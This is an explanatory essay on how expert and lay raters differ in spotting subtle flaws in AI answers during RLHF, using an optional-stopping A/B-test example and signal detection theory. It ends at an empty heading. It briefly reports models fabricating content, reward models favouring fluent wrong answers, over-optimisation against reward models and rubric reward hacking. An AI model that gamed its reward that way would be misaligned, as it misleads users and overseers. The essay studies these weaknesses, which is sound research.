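# Rater Expertise and the Detection of Subtle Flaws in AI Outputs

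## How human preferences train language models, and who supplies them

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, on people's judgements of their answers. A person reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Developers use many thousands of these choices to train a second model to predict which answer people will pick, then use its predictions to train the chatbot. They rely on RLHF mostly for answers that no program can check, such as advice, explanations and drafts.

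Preferences depend heavily on who supplies them. Anybody can see that a reply is in the wrong language, but a subtle flaw, one that affects an answer's quality without showing in its fluency, format, length or tone, is harder to detect. Domain experts, who have training or long practice in the subject, may spot such a flaw at a glance. Lay raters lack that training, whether or not they label answers for a living, and may have little to go on except surface cues, which are easily noticed features such as length, confidence and neat formatting. These cues only sometimes accompany quality.

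### A question about a checkout page

Suppose a shop owner asks a chatbot how to test whether a new checkout page raises sales. Currently 3% of visitors buy something, and the owner would care about a rise to 3.6%. The chatbot produces two answers, and both recommend showing the old page to a random half of visitors and the new page to the rest. Both also explain that the p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if the two pages actually sell equally well.

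Answer A is rather dry. It advises setting the size of the test in advance, at about 14,000 visitors per page for an 80% chance of detecting a rise of that size, and checking the p-value once, at the end. Answer B is better written, with a friendly opening and clear steps. It advises checking the results every day and stopping once p falls below 0.05.

That advice invalidates the test. With a threshold of 0.05, a single look at the data will show a "significant" difference 5% of the time even if the pages sell equally well. Each further look adds another chance of a false positive, and under Answer B's rule the owner stops at the first significant result and never sees the difference fade. With 1,400 visitors a day to each page, Answer A's test would last ten days. Ten daily looks raise the false positive rate from 5% to about 19%, and twenty raise it to about 25%. (Ten independent looks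 would give 40%, but the actual rate is lower because each day's running total includes the previous days' visitors.) An owner who keeps checking long enough will eventually see p fall below 0.05 even when the two pages are identical.

Statisticians call this optional stopping, or peeking, and the instruction to stop once p falls below 0.05 is enough for them to recognize it. Nothing in the answer looks wrong to a reader without statistical training, because the threshold is the customary one and checking every day sounds careful. The advice also resembles a valid method, sequential testing, which allows daily looks but at a stricter threshold of roughly 0.01 for each of ten looks. Experience is unlikely to correct the mistake, because an owner who adopts a useless page has a significant result to point to and no second shop to compare with.

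### From a choice to a reward

The standard recipe dates from 2022, when Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, turned OpenAI's model GPT-3 into an assistant called InstructGPT. Contractors began by writing good answers to prompts, and GPT-3 trained on these demonstrations, about 13,000 prompts' worth, until it could imitate them. The contractors then compared answers that the models had produced. For each of some 33,000 prompts, a contractor ranked between four and nine answers from best to worst. A ranking of four answers yields six preference pairs, and a ranking of nine yields 36. (A preference pair is two answers to one prompt, with a label for the better one.)

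These labels train the reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number. Training adjusts the model until preferred answers tend to score higher than rejected ones. The gap between two scores represents the log-odds that a labeller would choose the higher-scoring answer, a rule called the Bradley–Terry model. If a rater picks Answer B for the checkout question, training raises B's score and lowers A's. The label doesn't record the rater's reason, so a rater who chose B for its prose leaves the same label as one who chose it for its statistics.

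Training tends to discard even the strength of a preference. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes an early Anthropic assistant built along similar lines. Raters could mark how strongly they preferred one reply, but the team dropped the weakest preferences and gave the rest equal weight.

In the last stage the language model receives prompts and writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. In the basic version of InstructGPT's training, the quantity that the algorithm tries to raise is

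$$r(x,y)-\beta\,\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi^{\mathrm{SFT}}(y\mid x)}$$

Here $r(x,y)$ is the reward model's score for answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The fraction compares the probability of that answer under the model in training, $\pi$, with its probability under the model after it had learned to imitate the demonstrations, $\pi^{\mathrm{SFT}}$. The second term penalises the model for moving away from that earlier version, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. Ouyang and colleagues added it because a language model that is optimised too hard against a reward model can produce answers that score well but aren't good. Their final stage used 31,000 prompts and no human labels. From then on, the reward model applies whatever it learned from raters about Answer B to answers that no rater has read.

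The method worked very well by its own measure. Labellers preferred the answers of an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. But these labellers were the same kind of people who had supplied the training labels, so both groups would probably miss the same flaws. Another result from Ouyang and colleagues is harder to attribute to style. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, such as summaries, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. A lay rater can check a summary against the text on the screen, but has no such text for the checkout question.

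The usual argument for collecting preferences is that judging is easier than writing. In *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture from a course on RLHF, Lambert says that people can reliably tell which of two answers is better long before they could write the better one, and that developers use preferences when there is no right answer, as with two poems about a goldfish. This argument is convincing for poems but harder to apply to the checkout question. No program can mark the whole answer, but there is a right answer about when to stop the test, and a rater needs much the same knowledge to recognise it as to write it.

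### The raters of 2022

Bai and colleagues deliberately chose lay raters. They expected human feedback to be most useful where people have complex intuitions that are easy to elicit but hard to formalise, so they looked for tasks as familiar as possible. They recruited US-based workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and freelancers on Upwork. They kept those who wrote well and held interesting conversations, because they conjectured that these people would also judge well. The workers chatted with the models about whatever they liked and at each turn chose the more helpful and honest of two replies, which produced about 118,000 comparisons for helpfulness.

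The team told its workers that lying isn't helpful but did not expect them to do much fact-checking. The workers often preferred replies with broken web links. A rater can test a link in a few seconds, but finding the error in Answer B requires suspecting it first and knowing some statistics.

OpenAI's group was smaller and more closely managed. The company hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and the data-labelling firm Scale AI. They had passed a screening test, received detailed written instructions and could ask the researchers questions in a shared chat room. OpenAI used the test to select people who were sensitive to the preferences of different groups and good at identifying harmful outputs, and did not list knowledge of particular subjects among its aims.

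Both teams reported agreement, meaning how often raters give the same label. Raters choosing at random between two answers would agree 50% of the time. InstructGPT's training labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. A separate group from the same vendors, who had not taken the screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time. Bai and colleagues found about 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and their crowdworkers, and called this poor. These figures are now dated, and the tasks differed too much for a direct comparison. Agreement also doesn't measure accuracy, since raters can all pick the same wrong answer. Measuring accuracy requires an answer key, an independent record of which answer is correct, and none of these percentages is based on one.

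Bai and colleagues tested their reward model on a set of comparisons that researchers had written, where the better answer was known. One prompt asked how the US presidential election works. The better reply admitted to not knowing. The worse one was a fluent account of the Electoral College that gave the number of electors as 270 (it is 538) and the number needed to win as 250 (it is 270). The reward model scored the fluent account far higher. It made three confident errors on this set, and in each it scored a polished but misleading reply above an honest admission of ignorance.

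It is hard to say how much of this came from the crowdworkers. The researchers wrote the bad reply, but the reward model had been trained only on machine-written text, and the team suggests that this mismatch may explain why the model's score was so far off. Also, a reply that tells the user to search the web barely answers the question. The checkout pair avoids this second problem because both replies make a real attempt to answer.

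### Who rates in 2026

According to Lambert in *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online textbook on RLHF, professional workforces produce the preference data for the most popular models, but nobody outside the large AI companies knows the balance between human and AI preferences in the latest ones. As of 2026, no openly available model comes with both its full human preference data and an account of how the developers collected it. Developers usually buy the human data from vendors. A smaller contract might cost around $500,000 and deliver weekly batches over six weeks, and the buyer often discards much of the early batches.

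People still compare answers. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8, the document it published about that model, lists preference selection among the jobs the company gives to workers on data platforms. The passage is reproduced by ConductAtlas, a site that compares the policies of technology platforms. The number of people involved has grown far beyond the earlier 40 contractors. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, which draws on a risk report that Anthropic released in August 2026, reports that roughly 50,000 people had access to the company's human feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026 and generated about 133 million exchanges with its models. Outside vendors vetted these people. Most of the workers could hold open-ended conversations as well as rate answers, so it is unclear how many preference labels the 133 million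 exchanges include.

The work has also changed, and so have the people vendors look for. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (科技迷M, 2026), a Chinese version of a report from The Verge and New York Magazine, explains that chatbots trained on ratings became good at sounding clever but remained too unreliable for much real work. Software was the exception, because a computer can test whether code runs. No such test existed for a financial analysis or advertising copy, so AI companies set out to create one, and have paid professionals billions of dollars in total to write down what makes work in their field good. Mercor, one of the largest suppliers, reports that about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week.

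One of them, a former journalist and content marketer who goes by Katya in the report, joined a project with several hundred others. They wrote prompts that a user might send, then ideal answers, then an exhaustive list of the criteria that made each answer ideal. A single task took hours. When the client cancelled the project, Mercor offered her another one, rating chatbot conversations for tone and for how well the chatbot followed instructions. Many of the conversations were with people in Malaysia and Vietnam who seemed to be practising their English. Professionals on expert platforms therefore do not always work within their own field. Whether a rater counts as an expert depends on the answer being rated, so a copywriter who is an expert on advertising copy is a lay rater when the answer concerns the statistics of a checkout test.

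Raters' working conditions also matter. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the Communications Workers of America union on data workers in the United States, covers time pressure, unclear evaluation metrics and inadequate training. A rater who needs ten minutes to find the error in Answer B may not get that long.

Lists of criteria like Katya's are called rubrics, and they are now used as a training signal. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a procedure in which each prompt comes with its own weighted criteria. A language model acting as judge decides whether an answer meets each criterion, and a formula combines these yes-or-no verdicts into a reward between 0 and 1. Automatic checking is standard for mathematics and code. *Judging the Judges* (2026) describes rubrics as increasingly common where automatic checking is not available, and reports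 that the choice of judge alone substantially changes the quality of the trained model. Experts do not write all of the rubrics, because their time is expensive. *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the cost of hand-made medical rubrics prohibitive and surveys methods in which language models generate the criteria.

Expertise is still needed, but earlier, when the rubric is written. A rubric for the checkout question will catch the flaw in Answer B if the rubric writer included a criterion such as "fixes the number of visitors in advance, or corrects for repeated looks". A writer who did not know about peeking would more likely ask for clear, practical steps, and Answer B does well on those.

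AI judges raise the same difficulty, since developers often validate them against human raters. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), which tests whether AI assistants support their users' agency, compared the scores of an AI judge, OpenAI's o3, with those of crowdworkers. The 468 crowdworkers assessed 900 assistant responses, with about five assessments per response. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the judge's agreement with the crowdworkers' average score was 0.58, while an individual crowdworker's agreement with the average of the others was only 0.32. When the researchers read through the disagreements, they tended to side with the judge, and suggested that the crowdworkers may have lacked domain knowledge or time. This is decent evidence that the judge is no worse than a crowdworker on this task, but much weaker evidence about its ability to detect subtle flaws, because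 a judge and crowdworkers who all approved of Answer B would agree very well.

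## Telling two answers apart and preferring one of them

When a rater picks Answer B for the checkout question, the label records the rater's preference but not whether they could tell that B's advice is wrong. That ability is called discrimination, which means responding differently to sound and flawed answers, regardless of which one the rater prefers. A rater who rejected every answer with a peeking error and a rater who picked every such answer would discriminate equally well, because someone else could use either rater's choices to find the errors.

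The ability to tell two answers apart also differs from a readiness to find fault and from agreement with other raters. Psychologists separate these using signal detection theory, a mathematical account of decisions based on noisy evidence, which they first applied to perception.

### Sensitivity and criterion

The simplest case is a reviewer who reads one answer at a time and calls it sound or flawed. The theory assumes that every answer gives the reviewer some evidence of a flaw, perhaps only a feeling that something is off. Flawed answers give more evidence on average, but the amount varies with the answer and the reviewer's attention, so some sound answers seem worse than some flawed ones. The reviewer says "flawed" whenever the evidence exceeds a threshold, called the criterion.

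The hit rate, $H$, is the share of flawed answers that the reviewer calls flawed. The false-alarm rate, $F$, is the share of sound answers that the reviewer calls flawed. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the formulas that turn these two rates into sensitivity, $d'$, and the criterion, $c$:

$$d' = z(H)-z(F), \qquad c=-\tfrac{1}{2}\,[\,z(H)+z(F)\,]$$

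The function $z$ converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations from the middle, so $z(0.5)$ is 0 and $z(0.84)$ is about 1. Sensitivity, $d'$, is the distance between the average evidence from flawed answers and the average evidence from sound ones, measured in standard deviations of the noise. A reviewer with a $d'$ of 0 cannot tell flawed answers from sound ones. The criterion, $c$, is the threshold's distance from the midpoint between the two averages. A reviewer who readily calls answers flawed has a negative $c$, and one who is reluctant to do so has a positive $c$.

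Suppose a strict reviewer flags 93% of flawed answers and 31% of sound ones, while a lenient reviewer flags 69% and 7%. Both have a $d'$ of 2 and differ only in $c$, which is −0.5 for the strict reviewer and 0.5 for the lenient one. Even if they had the same evidence about every answer, they would disagree about 24% of them.

Radiologists had a similar problem. In 1949 Garland told the Radiological Society of North America that they sometimes classified the same X-ray differently, which the profession found disturbing and mysterious. According to Stanislaw and Todorov, differing criteria were part of the explanation. The remedy was to have radiologists go through all the images with a low criterion, then re-examine the positive ones with a high criterion.

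Where the criterion should sit depends on how common flaws are and what each kind of mistake costs. Landy, in *Signal Detection Theory*, derives the best position. Measured from the midpoint, it is

$$c_{\text{best}}=\frac{1}{d'}\,\ln\!\left[\frac{P(\text{sound})}{P(\text{flawed})}\times\frac{\text{cost of a false alarm}}{\text{cost of a miss}}\right]$$

If one answer in ten has a flaw and both mistakes cost the same, a reviewer with a $d'$ of 2 makes the fewest mistakes with a criterion of about 1.1. That reviewer catches only 46% of the flawed answers, and wrongly flags 2% of the sound ones. So a low hit rate is poor evidence of low ability when flaws are rare. (People tend to move their criterion in the direction that the formula recommends, but less far.)

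Hit rates can be misleading, because language models with similarly low ones can differ greatly in how well they tell two kinds of text apart. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) describes pilot work in which four commercial models judged whether German chat messages came from a person or an AI, and rated their confidence. No model identified more than 16% of the AI-written messages with any version of the prompt. Yet Claude Opus 4.6's ratings ranked an AI-written message above a human one 69% to 90% of the time, depending on the prompt, compared with 20% to 34% for GPT-5.4-mini and 50% by chance. Opus could tell the two kinds of message apart but had a very high criterion for calling one AI-written, whereas GPT-5.4-mini tended to rank them in the wrong order.

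The $d'$ formula assumes that the evidence from sound answers and the evidence from flawed answers are normally distributed with equal spread. If they are not, $d'$ no longer measures sensitivity alone and changes with the reviewer's criterion, even if the reviewer's ability stays the same.

### The checkout pair

With a preference pair, the rater needs no threshold for calling an answer flawed. It is enough to choose the answer with less evidence of a flaw. The evidence from each answer has a noise of one standard deviation, and the difference between two independent amounts of this kind has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$. A rater with sensitivity $d'$ therefore picks the sound answer with probability $p=\Phi(d'/\sqrt{2})$, where $\Phi$ reverses $z$ and converts standard deviations back into a proportion. Solving for sensitivity gives

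$$d'=\sqrt{2}\;z(p)$$

Suppose that three groups of raters compare the two checkout answers.

| Raters | Choose Answer A | $z(p)$ | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 90% | 1.28 | 1.81 |
| Lay raters with nothing to go on | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Lay raters drawn to B's polish | 40% | −0.25 | −0.36 |

These percentages are unreliable unless they come from many judgements. If 40 out of 100 raters choose A, that is only about two standard errors below an even split, while 400 out of 1,000 would leave no real doubt that the split is uneven. The order of the answers matters too. Landy notes that people in forced-choice experiments often favour one of the two positions, so half of the raters should see A first and the rest should see it second.

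A group average can also hide differences between individual raters. If lay raters choose A 50% of the time, they may all be guessing, or half may see the error in B and always choose A while the other half always choose B for its prose. Telling these cases apart requires repeated choices by the same people on similar pairs, because with one label per person both cases produce the same average.

### Below chance

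Measured against an answer key, the raters at 40% do worse than chance. A score reliably below chance means that the judge tends to see stronger evidence for a category in texts that don't belong to it than in texts that do. As Laubrock points out, a criterion biased towards one response cannot produce this pattern, because the bias moves the threshold for all texts alike.

Stanislaw and Todorov list sampling error and confusion about the responses, such as saying yes when one means no, as ordinary causes of a negative $d'$. Neither applies to a large group of raters who understand the task and prefer B. They are responding consistently to a real difference in polish, and in this pair the flawed answer is more polished.

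Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026) found a clear case of this in *Beyond pass or fail*. They showed judges pairs of short answers about stories involving deception or irony, one written by a person and one by GPT-4. Some judges had to find the AI's answer and others the person's. When GPT-4 was the judge and had to find the person's answer, it scored a $d'$ of −1.11, or about −0.8 on the scale used for the checkout pair. Yet a simple statistical model could tell the two sources apart with 98% accuracy. Length was the most useful clue, because GPT-4 wrote longer answers, and as a judge it relied on length about as heavily as the human judges did. But it tended to pick the longer answer whichever source it was asked to find. GPT-5, in a later round with its own answers in the pairs, did well on both tasks.

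Good experience can produce the same reversal. Laubrock included 2,000 correctly labelled examples of human and AI-written news texts in a language model's training data. The model became better at judging newspaper and textbook passages, but its judgements of chat messages reversed, because features that indicated AI writing in one genre indicated human writing in another. Polish may mislead raters in the same way. Well-written answers are probably better on the whole, so a rater who has learned to trust good prose may do well in general but choose the wrong answer in a pair like the checkout pair.

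The choice of test pairs therefore matters. Suppose the flawed answer is the more polished one in half the pairs shown to the raters drawn to polish. They will choose correctly in 40% of those pairs and 60% of the others, so their overall score will be 50%, the score they would get by guessing.

The difference between guessing and a consistent error becomes obvious when developers pool judgements. A majority vote of 101 guessers on the checkout pair is still a coin toss. If each rater has a 40% chance of choosing A, the majority will choose it only about 2% of the time. More raters make the vote for B more certain. (An even split can also mean that two answers really are about equally good, which is a different situation from a flaw that nobody saw.)

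### Three reasons for choosing Answer B

Zhao and colleagues distinguish between information that a text lacks and information that it contains but the judge fails to extract. The experts' 90% on the checkout pair shows that the information needed to detect the error is present. A lay rater may still choose B for any of three reasons.

A rater who has never heard of optional stopping can read "stop once p falls below 0.05" carefully and still find nothing wrong with it. Another may have learned about optional stopping in a statistics course but fail to recognize it while skimming the fourth step of a friendly list. Others may notice the error but still choose B because they care more about clarity. They might reason that a shop owner will follow B's steps but would give up on A halfway through.

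There are close parallels in food research. In *Trained vs. consumer panels for analytical testing*, Ares and Varela report that some consumers miss defects that trained tasters detect, that consumers may not connect an off-flavour with deterioration, and that some prefer the defective sample.

All three kinds of rater give the same label, so telling them apart requires an experiment. A researcher could change one feature of the comparison at a time and see which raters switch to Answer A.

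| Change to the comparison | Lacks the category | Knows it but missed the instance | Saw the flaw but prefers clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| More time, same question | Stays with B | Often switches to A | Stays with B |
| "Which answer is correct?", ignoring style | Still guesses or follows polish | Sometimes switches, because the question prompts a closer look | Switches to A |
| Highlight the stopping rule without comment | Stays with B | Switches to A and can say why | Stays with B |

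The highlighting has to come without an explanation, because an explanation would teach the category to raters who lacked it. Harmless sentences in other answers also have to be highlighted, or raters will learn that a highlight means an error and switch without understanding the error. An explanation is still useful as a last step. If raters who ignored the highlight choose A once someone explains optional stopping, they probably didn't choose it earlier because they lacked the category, although some may just be deferring to the explainer.

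Each version should go to a separate group of raters, since a rater who has just hunted for mistakes will read the next pair differently. Asking raters for their reasons takes less work and gives some further evidence. Zhao and colleagues had their judges explain each choice, then compared the explanations with the features that best predicted the choices. The human judges' explanations matched those features comparatively well.

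A $d'$ calculated from preferences can badly understate what raters know. When asked which answer is correct, the raters who prefer clarity might choose A 90% of the time, as the experts do, for a $d'$ of 1.81. When asked which answer they prefer, they might choose A only 40% of the time, for a $d'$ of −0.36. The calculation counts every choice of B as a failure to find the sound answer, even though these raters were choosing the answer they preferred. The preference-based $d'$ still measures how well the labels separate sound answers from flawed ones, which is what matters for training a reward model.

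### Agreement without accuracy

Developers who have no answer key often use agreement between raters as a substitute for accuracy, but raters can agree because they rely on the same surface cue. If raters who know nothing about statistics choose the more polished answer 90% of the time, two of them will agree on 82% of pairs, because $0.9^2+0.1^2=0.82$. If the sound answer is the more polished one in half of the pairs, these raters will be right half of the time, with a $d'$ of 0. Experts who choose the sound answer 90% of the time also agree on 82% of pairs, so the agreement rate cannot distinguish the two groups.

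InstructGPT's training labellers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. Raters who each picked the more polished answer 84% of the time, and had no other information, would agree about as often. There is no reason to think the labellers behaved this way, but the agreement rate doesn't rule it out.

The rate at which two raters agree only loosely limits how accurate they can be. When they disagree about a pair that has one correct answer, exactly one of them is right. When they agree, they are both right or both wrong. If they agree on 63% of pairs, as Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers did, their average accuracy could be anywhere from 18.5% to 81.5%. At 72.6% agreement the range is wider, from about 14% to 86%. Low agreement therefore means that the raters cannot all be very accurate, but high agreement is possible whether they are mostly right or mostly wrong.

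Shared cues that mislead people are also common outside statistics. Laubrock cites research on readers who judged whether a person or an AI wrote a text. They wrongly took first-person pronouns and mentions of personal experience as signs of a human author, and readers in such studies generally perform close to chance. In a 2011 olive oil study by Delgado and Guinard, which Ares and Varela discuss, most consumers' liking scores did not match experts' quality ratings. Flavours that experts classify as defects (fusty, musty and rancid) were among the things that made consumers like an oil, so a company that measured quality by consensus among those consumers could choose defective oil.

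### Trained panels and consumers

Food companies have long had to ask both whether people can tell two products apart and which one they like. A manufacturer that switches to a cheaper ingredient needs to know whether the biscuit tastes different and whether customers will mind. Companies traditionally put these questions to different people. Lawless (2013), in *Quantitative Sensory Analysis*, calls it the field's central dogma that the test must match the question. Trained panelists, whom the company has screened for normal senses, act as measuring instruments. They describe how products differ but aren't asked which they like. Questions about liking go to regular users of the product, whose sensory acuity doesn't matter.

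The best-known difference test is the triangle test, whose procedure the International Organization for Standardization publishes in *Sensory analysis* (2021). Each assessor gets three coded samples, two of one product and one of another, and has to pick the odd one out. Assessors who can't tell must guess, and a guess is right one time in three. The organisers use all six possible sample orders equally often. A test for a difference usually takes 24 to 30 assessors. With 30, guessing would yield about 10 correct answers, and at least 15 are needed to conclude at the 5% level that a difference exists. If a quarter of the assessors taste the difference and the rest guess, the expected number of correct answers is also 15.

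Two of ISO's rules apply to the checkout pair. Organisers must mask irrelevant differences, for instance with coloured light when one sample is darker. They also must not ask which sample the assessor prefers after the assessor has picked the odd one, because that choice may bias the reply. Ordinary preference pairs aren't masked, so A and B differ in tone and layout as well as in statistics. Masking them would mean taking Answer B and changing only its stopping rule, which gives two equally friendly answers, one of them correct. Raters who had judged by polish should then pick the correct answer 50% of the time, while the experts should do at least as well as before.

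The triangle test doesn't carry over easily to text. Two copies of an answer are identical, so any careful reader could find the odd one out by comparing the words, without realizing that the difference matters. A better version would use two sound answers that are worded differently and one flawed answer.

The wording of the question also affects how much ability a test measures. Lawless explains that tests that name the attribute ("which of these is sweetest?") are generally more sensitive than tests that require finding the odd one out. A taster with a $d'$ of 1 finds the odd sample only about 42% of the time, but can pick the sweetest of the same three about 63% of the time. Looking for the odd one fails when noise makes the two identical samples seem different. The sensory scientist Jan Frijters worked out this explanation in "The Paradox of Discriminatory Nondiscriminators Resolved",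 according to his *Obituary*. By the same logic, asking "which answer gives the wrong rule for stopping the test?" should reveal more of a rater's knowledge than asking which answer is better. But Lawless adds that assessors must understand the attribute, and a rater who lacks the category doesn't understand it.

A preference test cannot substitute for any of this. ASTM, another standards organisation, says its paired preference procedure does not address whether people perceive the samples as different. In *Paired preference tests using placebo pairs*, a majority of consumers reported a preference between two identical samples (a placebo pair). Christensen, Ennis and colleagues, in *Paired preference data with a no-preference option*, call it well established that a sizable proportion do so even when they can answer "no preference". *Measuring Simple Preferences* (1985) warns that when people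 cannot tell the products apart, their choices reflect chance and bias the results. Developers could adapt the placebo pair for AI answers by including pairs that experts consider equally good and measuring how strongly raters claim to prefer one.

The strict division of labour between trained panels and consumers has weakened. Ares and Varela argue that consumers can do most analytical work with a suitable method, such as sorting samples into groups instead of rating intensities on a scale. In many studies, the averages from consumers resemble those from trained panels. The main exception is quality control, where a company needs people who can catch small defects before a batch leaves the factory. Ares and Varela doubt that consumers could ever replace trained panels for this work, and they expect trained assessors to do better whenever the differences are subtle. Finding the error in Answer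 B is much closer to quality control than to developing a new product.

One can object that a consumer product should be judged by whether customers like it. If only trained tasters notice a difference, a manufacturer may be right to ignore it. Trained panels can also miss what customers care about. Ares and Varela give the example of two espressos that differ in their crema, the foam on top. To keep the samples uniform, a panel may taste coffee pooled in a thermos, which destroys the foam. The panel then finds the two equally bitter, while customers drinking from the cup reject one as too bitter. Statisticians who judged only correctness might likewise approve an answer too dry for a shop owner to finish.

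This is a fair argument for letting lay raters judge B's friendly opening, but a much weaker one for letting them judge the stopping rule. Someone who enjoys rancid olive oil gets most of what they wanted from it. The shop owner, however, wanted to know whether the new page sells more, and enjoying Answer B doesn't help them find out.

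## What experts learn to see

Statisticians can spot the error in Answer B from a single instruction that lay raters may not question. Both groups read the same words, so the difference has to come from what the statisticians have learned.

Psychologists have studied differences between experts and novices for decades, mostly using visual material such as birds, fingerprints and X-rays. Their experiments show in some detail how practice lets experts tell apart things that look alike to everyone else. The same explanation may not cover written answers, because finding a mistake in an argument seems closer to reasoning than to seeing.

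### Discovery and fluency

Perceptual learning is a lasting improvement, through practice, in picking out the features that matter for a task. Eleanor Gibson, the psychologist who pioneered the subject in the 1960s, had in mind skills as different as tasting wine, landing an aircraft and telling male chicks from female ones. One mechanism that *Perceptual Learning* (Goldstone, 1998) describes is increased attention to the features that are important for the task.

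Kellman and Massey (2013), in *Perceptual Learning, Cognition, and Expertise*, divide the effects of practice into discovery and fluency. Discovery means finding out which features are relevant and learning to ignore the others. It includes picking up relationships between features, which beginners often miss entirely. Fluency means extracting the same information faster and with less effort. (*Visual discrimination training increases the speed stimulus processing*, an experiment with Japanese characters, found this speeding-up in people who practised telling the characters apart.)

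Learning to recognise patterns frees attention, which helps people learn more patterns. In 1899 Bryan and Harter reported that telegraph operators learning Morse code stopped improving for a while, then improved again as they kept practising. They thought the extra practice made familiar patterns effortless, which left the operators with attention to spare for more complex ones.

The distinction fits two of the lay raters who chose Answer B. One had never heard of optional stopping, so had not made the discovery. The other knew about it but skimmed past it for lack of fluency.

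People can know the rules well and still lack fluency. Kellman, Massey and Son studied 42 pupils halfway through a first course in algebra. The pupils solved about 80% of simple equations correctly, but an equation like x + 4 = 12 took them 28 seconds on average. Someone with more experience sees the answer at a glance. The researchers concluded that the pupils had learned the facts and procedures but were slow to see the structure of an equation.

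They then gave the pupils two 40-minute sessions without any equations to solve. In each trial, the pupils saw an equation and picked which of four others followed from it by a legal step. For example, 6y + 5x − 20 = 43 can become 6y − 20 = 43 − 5x but not 6y − 20 = 43 + 5x. After each choice, the pupils learned whether they were right. Their accuracy rose from about 57% to 85%, and the time per choice fell from nearly 12 seconds to about 7. When they went back to solving equations, each took them about 12.5 seconds instead of 28, and they were just as fast two weeks later.

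Some of this gain may come from spending 80 more minutes with equations, but it is large for a task that the pupils hadn't practised. Kellman and Massey argue that being able to state a rule doesn't make a person quick to recognise where it applies. Someone who has taken algebra can explain how to multiply out a bracket, but needs some practice to see immediately that m is 1 in mx + my = x + y (unless x + y = 0).

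### Robins, squares and syllables

People usually name things at a middle level of detail. If they see a picture of a robin, most will call it a bird, rather than an animal or a robin, and they are also quickest to confirm that it is a bird. Rosch and colleagues established this in 1976 and called this middle level the basic level. They suspected that experts might be different, partly because one participant, an airplane mechanic, answered questions about airplanes very differently from everyone else.

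Tanaka and Taylor (1991), in *Object Categories and Expertise*, studied 12 dog experts and 12 birdwatchers, all with at least ten years' experience. Everyone answered questions about both dogs and birds, so each person was an expert in one half of the study and a novice in the other. When asked to list animals' characteristics, participants added almost as many new ones for a specific kind, such as a robin, as for birds in general, but only in their own field. Birdwatchers also listed about five behaviours per specific bird, while dog experts listed about three. The birdwatchers had evidently learned to pay attention to things like feeding and habitat.

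In another experiment, participants saw a word on a screen, then a picture, and pressed a key to say whether the two matched. The table gives the average times for correct matches across both groups of experts.

| Pictures from | Specific word ("robin") | Basic word ("bird") |
|---|---|---|
| The participant's own field | 622 ms | 623 ms |
| The other field | 778 ms | 688 ms |

Experts took about a tenth of a second longer to confirm the specific category than the basic one outside their field, but there was no such difference within it. They also made fewer mistakes with specific words in their own field (2%, compared with 10% in the other field). Tanaka and Philibert (2022), in *The Expertise of Perception*, describe this as a downward shift, in which experts recognise objects in their field at a more specific level than novices do.

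A similar shift would explain much about the checkout pair. A lay rater may see both A and B as advice about testing a web page, and so notice mainly the difference in tone. A statistician sees a test with a fixed sample in one and optional stopping in the other.

But years in a field do not guarantee the shift. When the participants named pictures as quickly as possible, the birdwatchers used the specific name for 74% of the birds, while the dog experts used it for only 40% of the dogs. Tanaka and Taylor point out that birdwatching consists largely of identifying species, whereas dog experts mostly train, groom and breed dogs of one or two breeds. Only one of the dog experts had worked directly with the breeds in the pictures. By the same reasoning, a statistician who spends the day building forecasts may be slower to notice peeking than one who reviews experiments.

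Categories also affect how well people can tell two things apart. In the classic demonstration, Liberman and colleagues built a series of artificial syllables that changed in equal steps from "be" through "de" to "ge". Listeners heard two syllables, then a repeat of one, and had to say which it was. They did best when they heard the two syllables as different categories, such as "be" and "de", even though the physical difference was no larger. Psychologists call this categorical perception.

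The strictest explanation is that listeners keep only the labels. If they gave the two syllables different labels, they match the repeat to one of them, and otherwise they guess. Goldstone and Hendrickson (2009), in *Categorical perception*, give the resulting probability of a correct answer as

$$P=\tfrac{1}{2}\left[1+(p_1-p_2)^2\right]$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the probabilities that the listener will call the first and the second syllable "be". If these are 90% and 10%, the listener will be right 82% of the time. If both are 90%, the listener can only guess, however different the sounds are physically.

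Real listeners do better than the formula predicts, so they must also remember something of the sound itself. The formula becomes more accurate the longer they have to hold the sounds in memory. This may matter for raters, who cannot read two long answers at once, so they have to compare the second with what they remember of the first. A rater who has classed both checkout answers as "sensible advice" may remember little else about the stopping rule.

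Speech sounds are a special case, because people might be born with some of the boundaries between them. Goldstone (1994), in *Influences of categorization on perceptual discrimination*, therefore used made-up categories. His stimuli included 16 squares, one for each combination of four sizes and four levels of brightness. Some participants learned to sort them into two groups by brightness, and others by size. Afterwards they saw either two neighbouring squares from the set or the same square twice, and had to say whether the two were identical.

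Goldstone found that people who had sorted squares by brightness became better at detecting differences in brightness than people who had sorted by size or had no training. They improved along the whole range, but most at the boundary between the two categories. He measured sensitivity (d′), which separates better discrimination from a greater readiness to say "different". He found much less evidence that training makes members of the same category harder to tell apart, so learning a category seems mainly to add distinctions rather than remove them, at least in this task.

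Some of experts' advantage may come from having names for what they see. In one experiment that Goldstone and Hendrickson discuss, people were faster at telling two colours apart when their language had different names for them. This speed advantage disappeared when they did a verbal task at the same time, but not when they did a spatial one.

### Lookalikes

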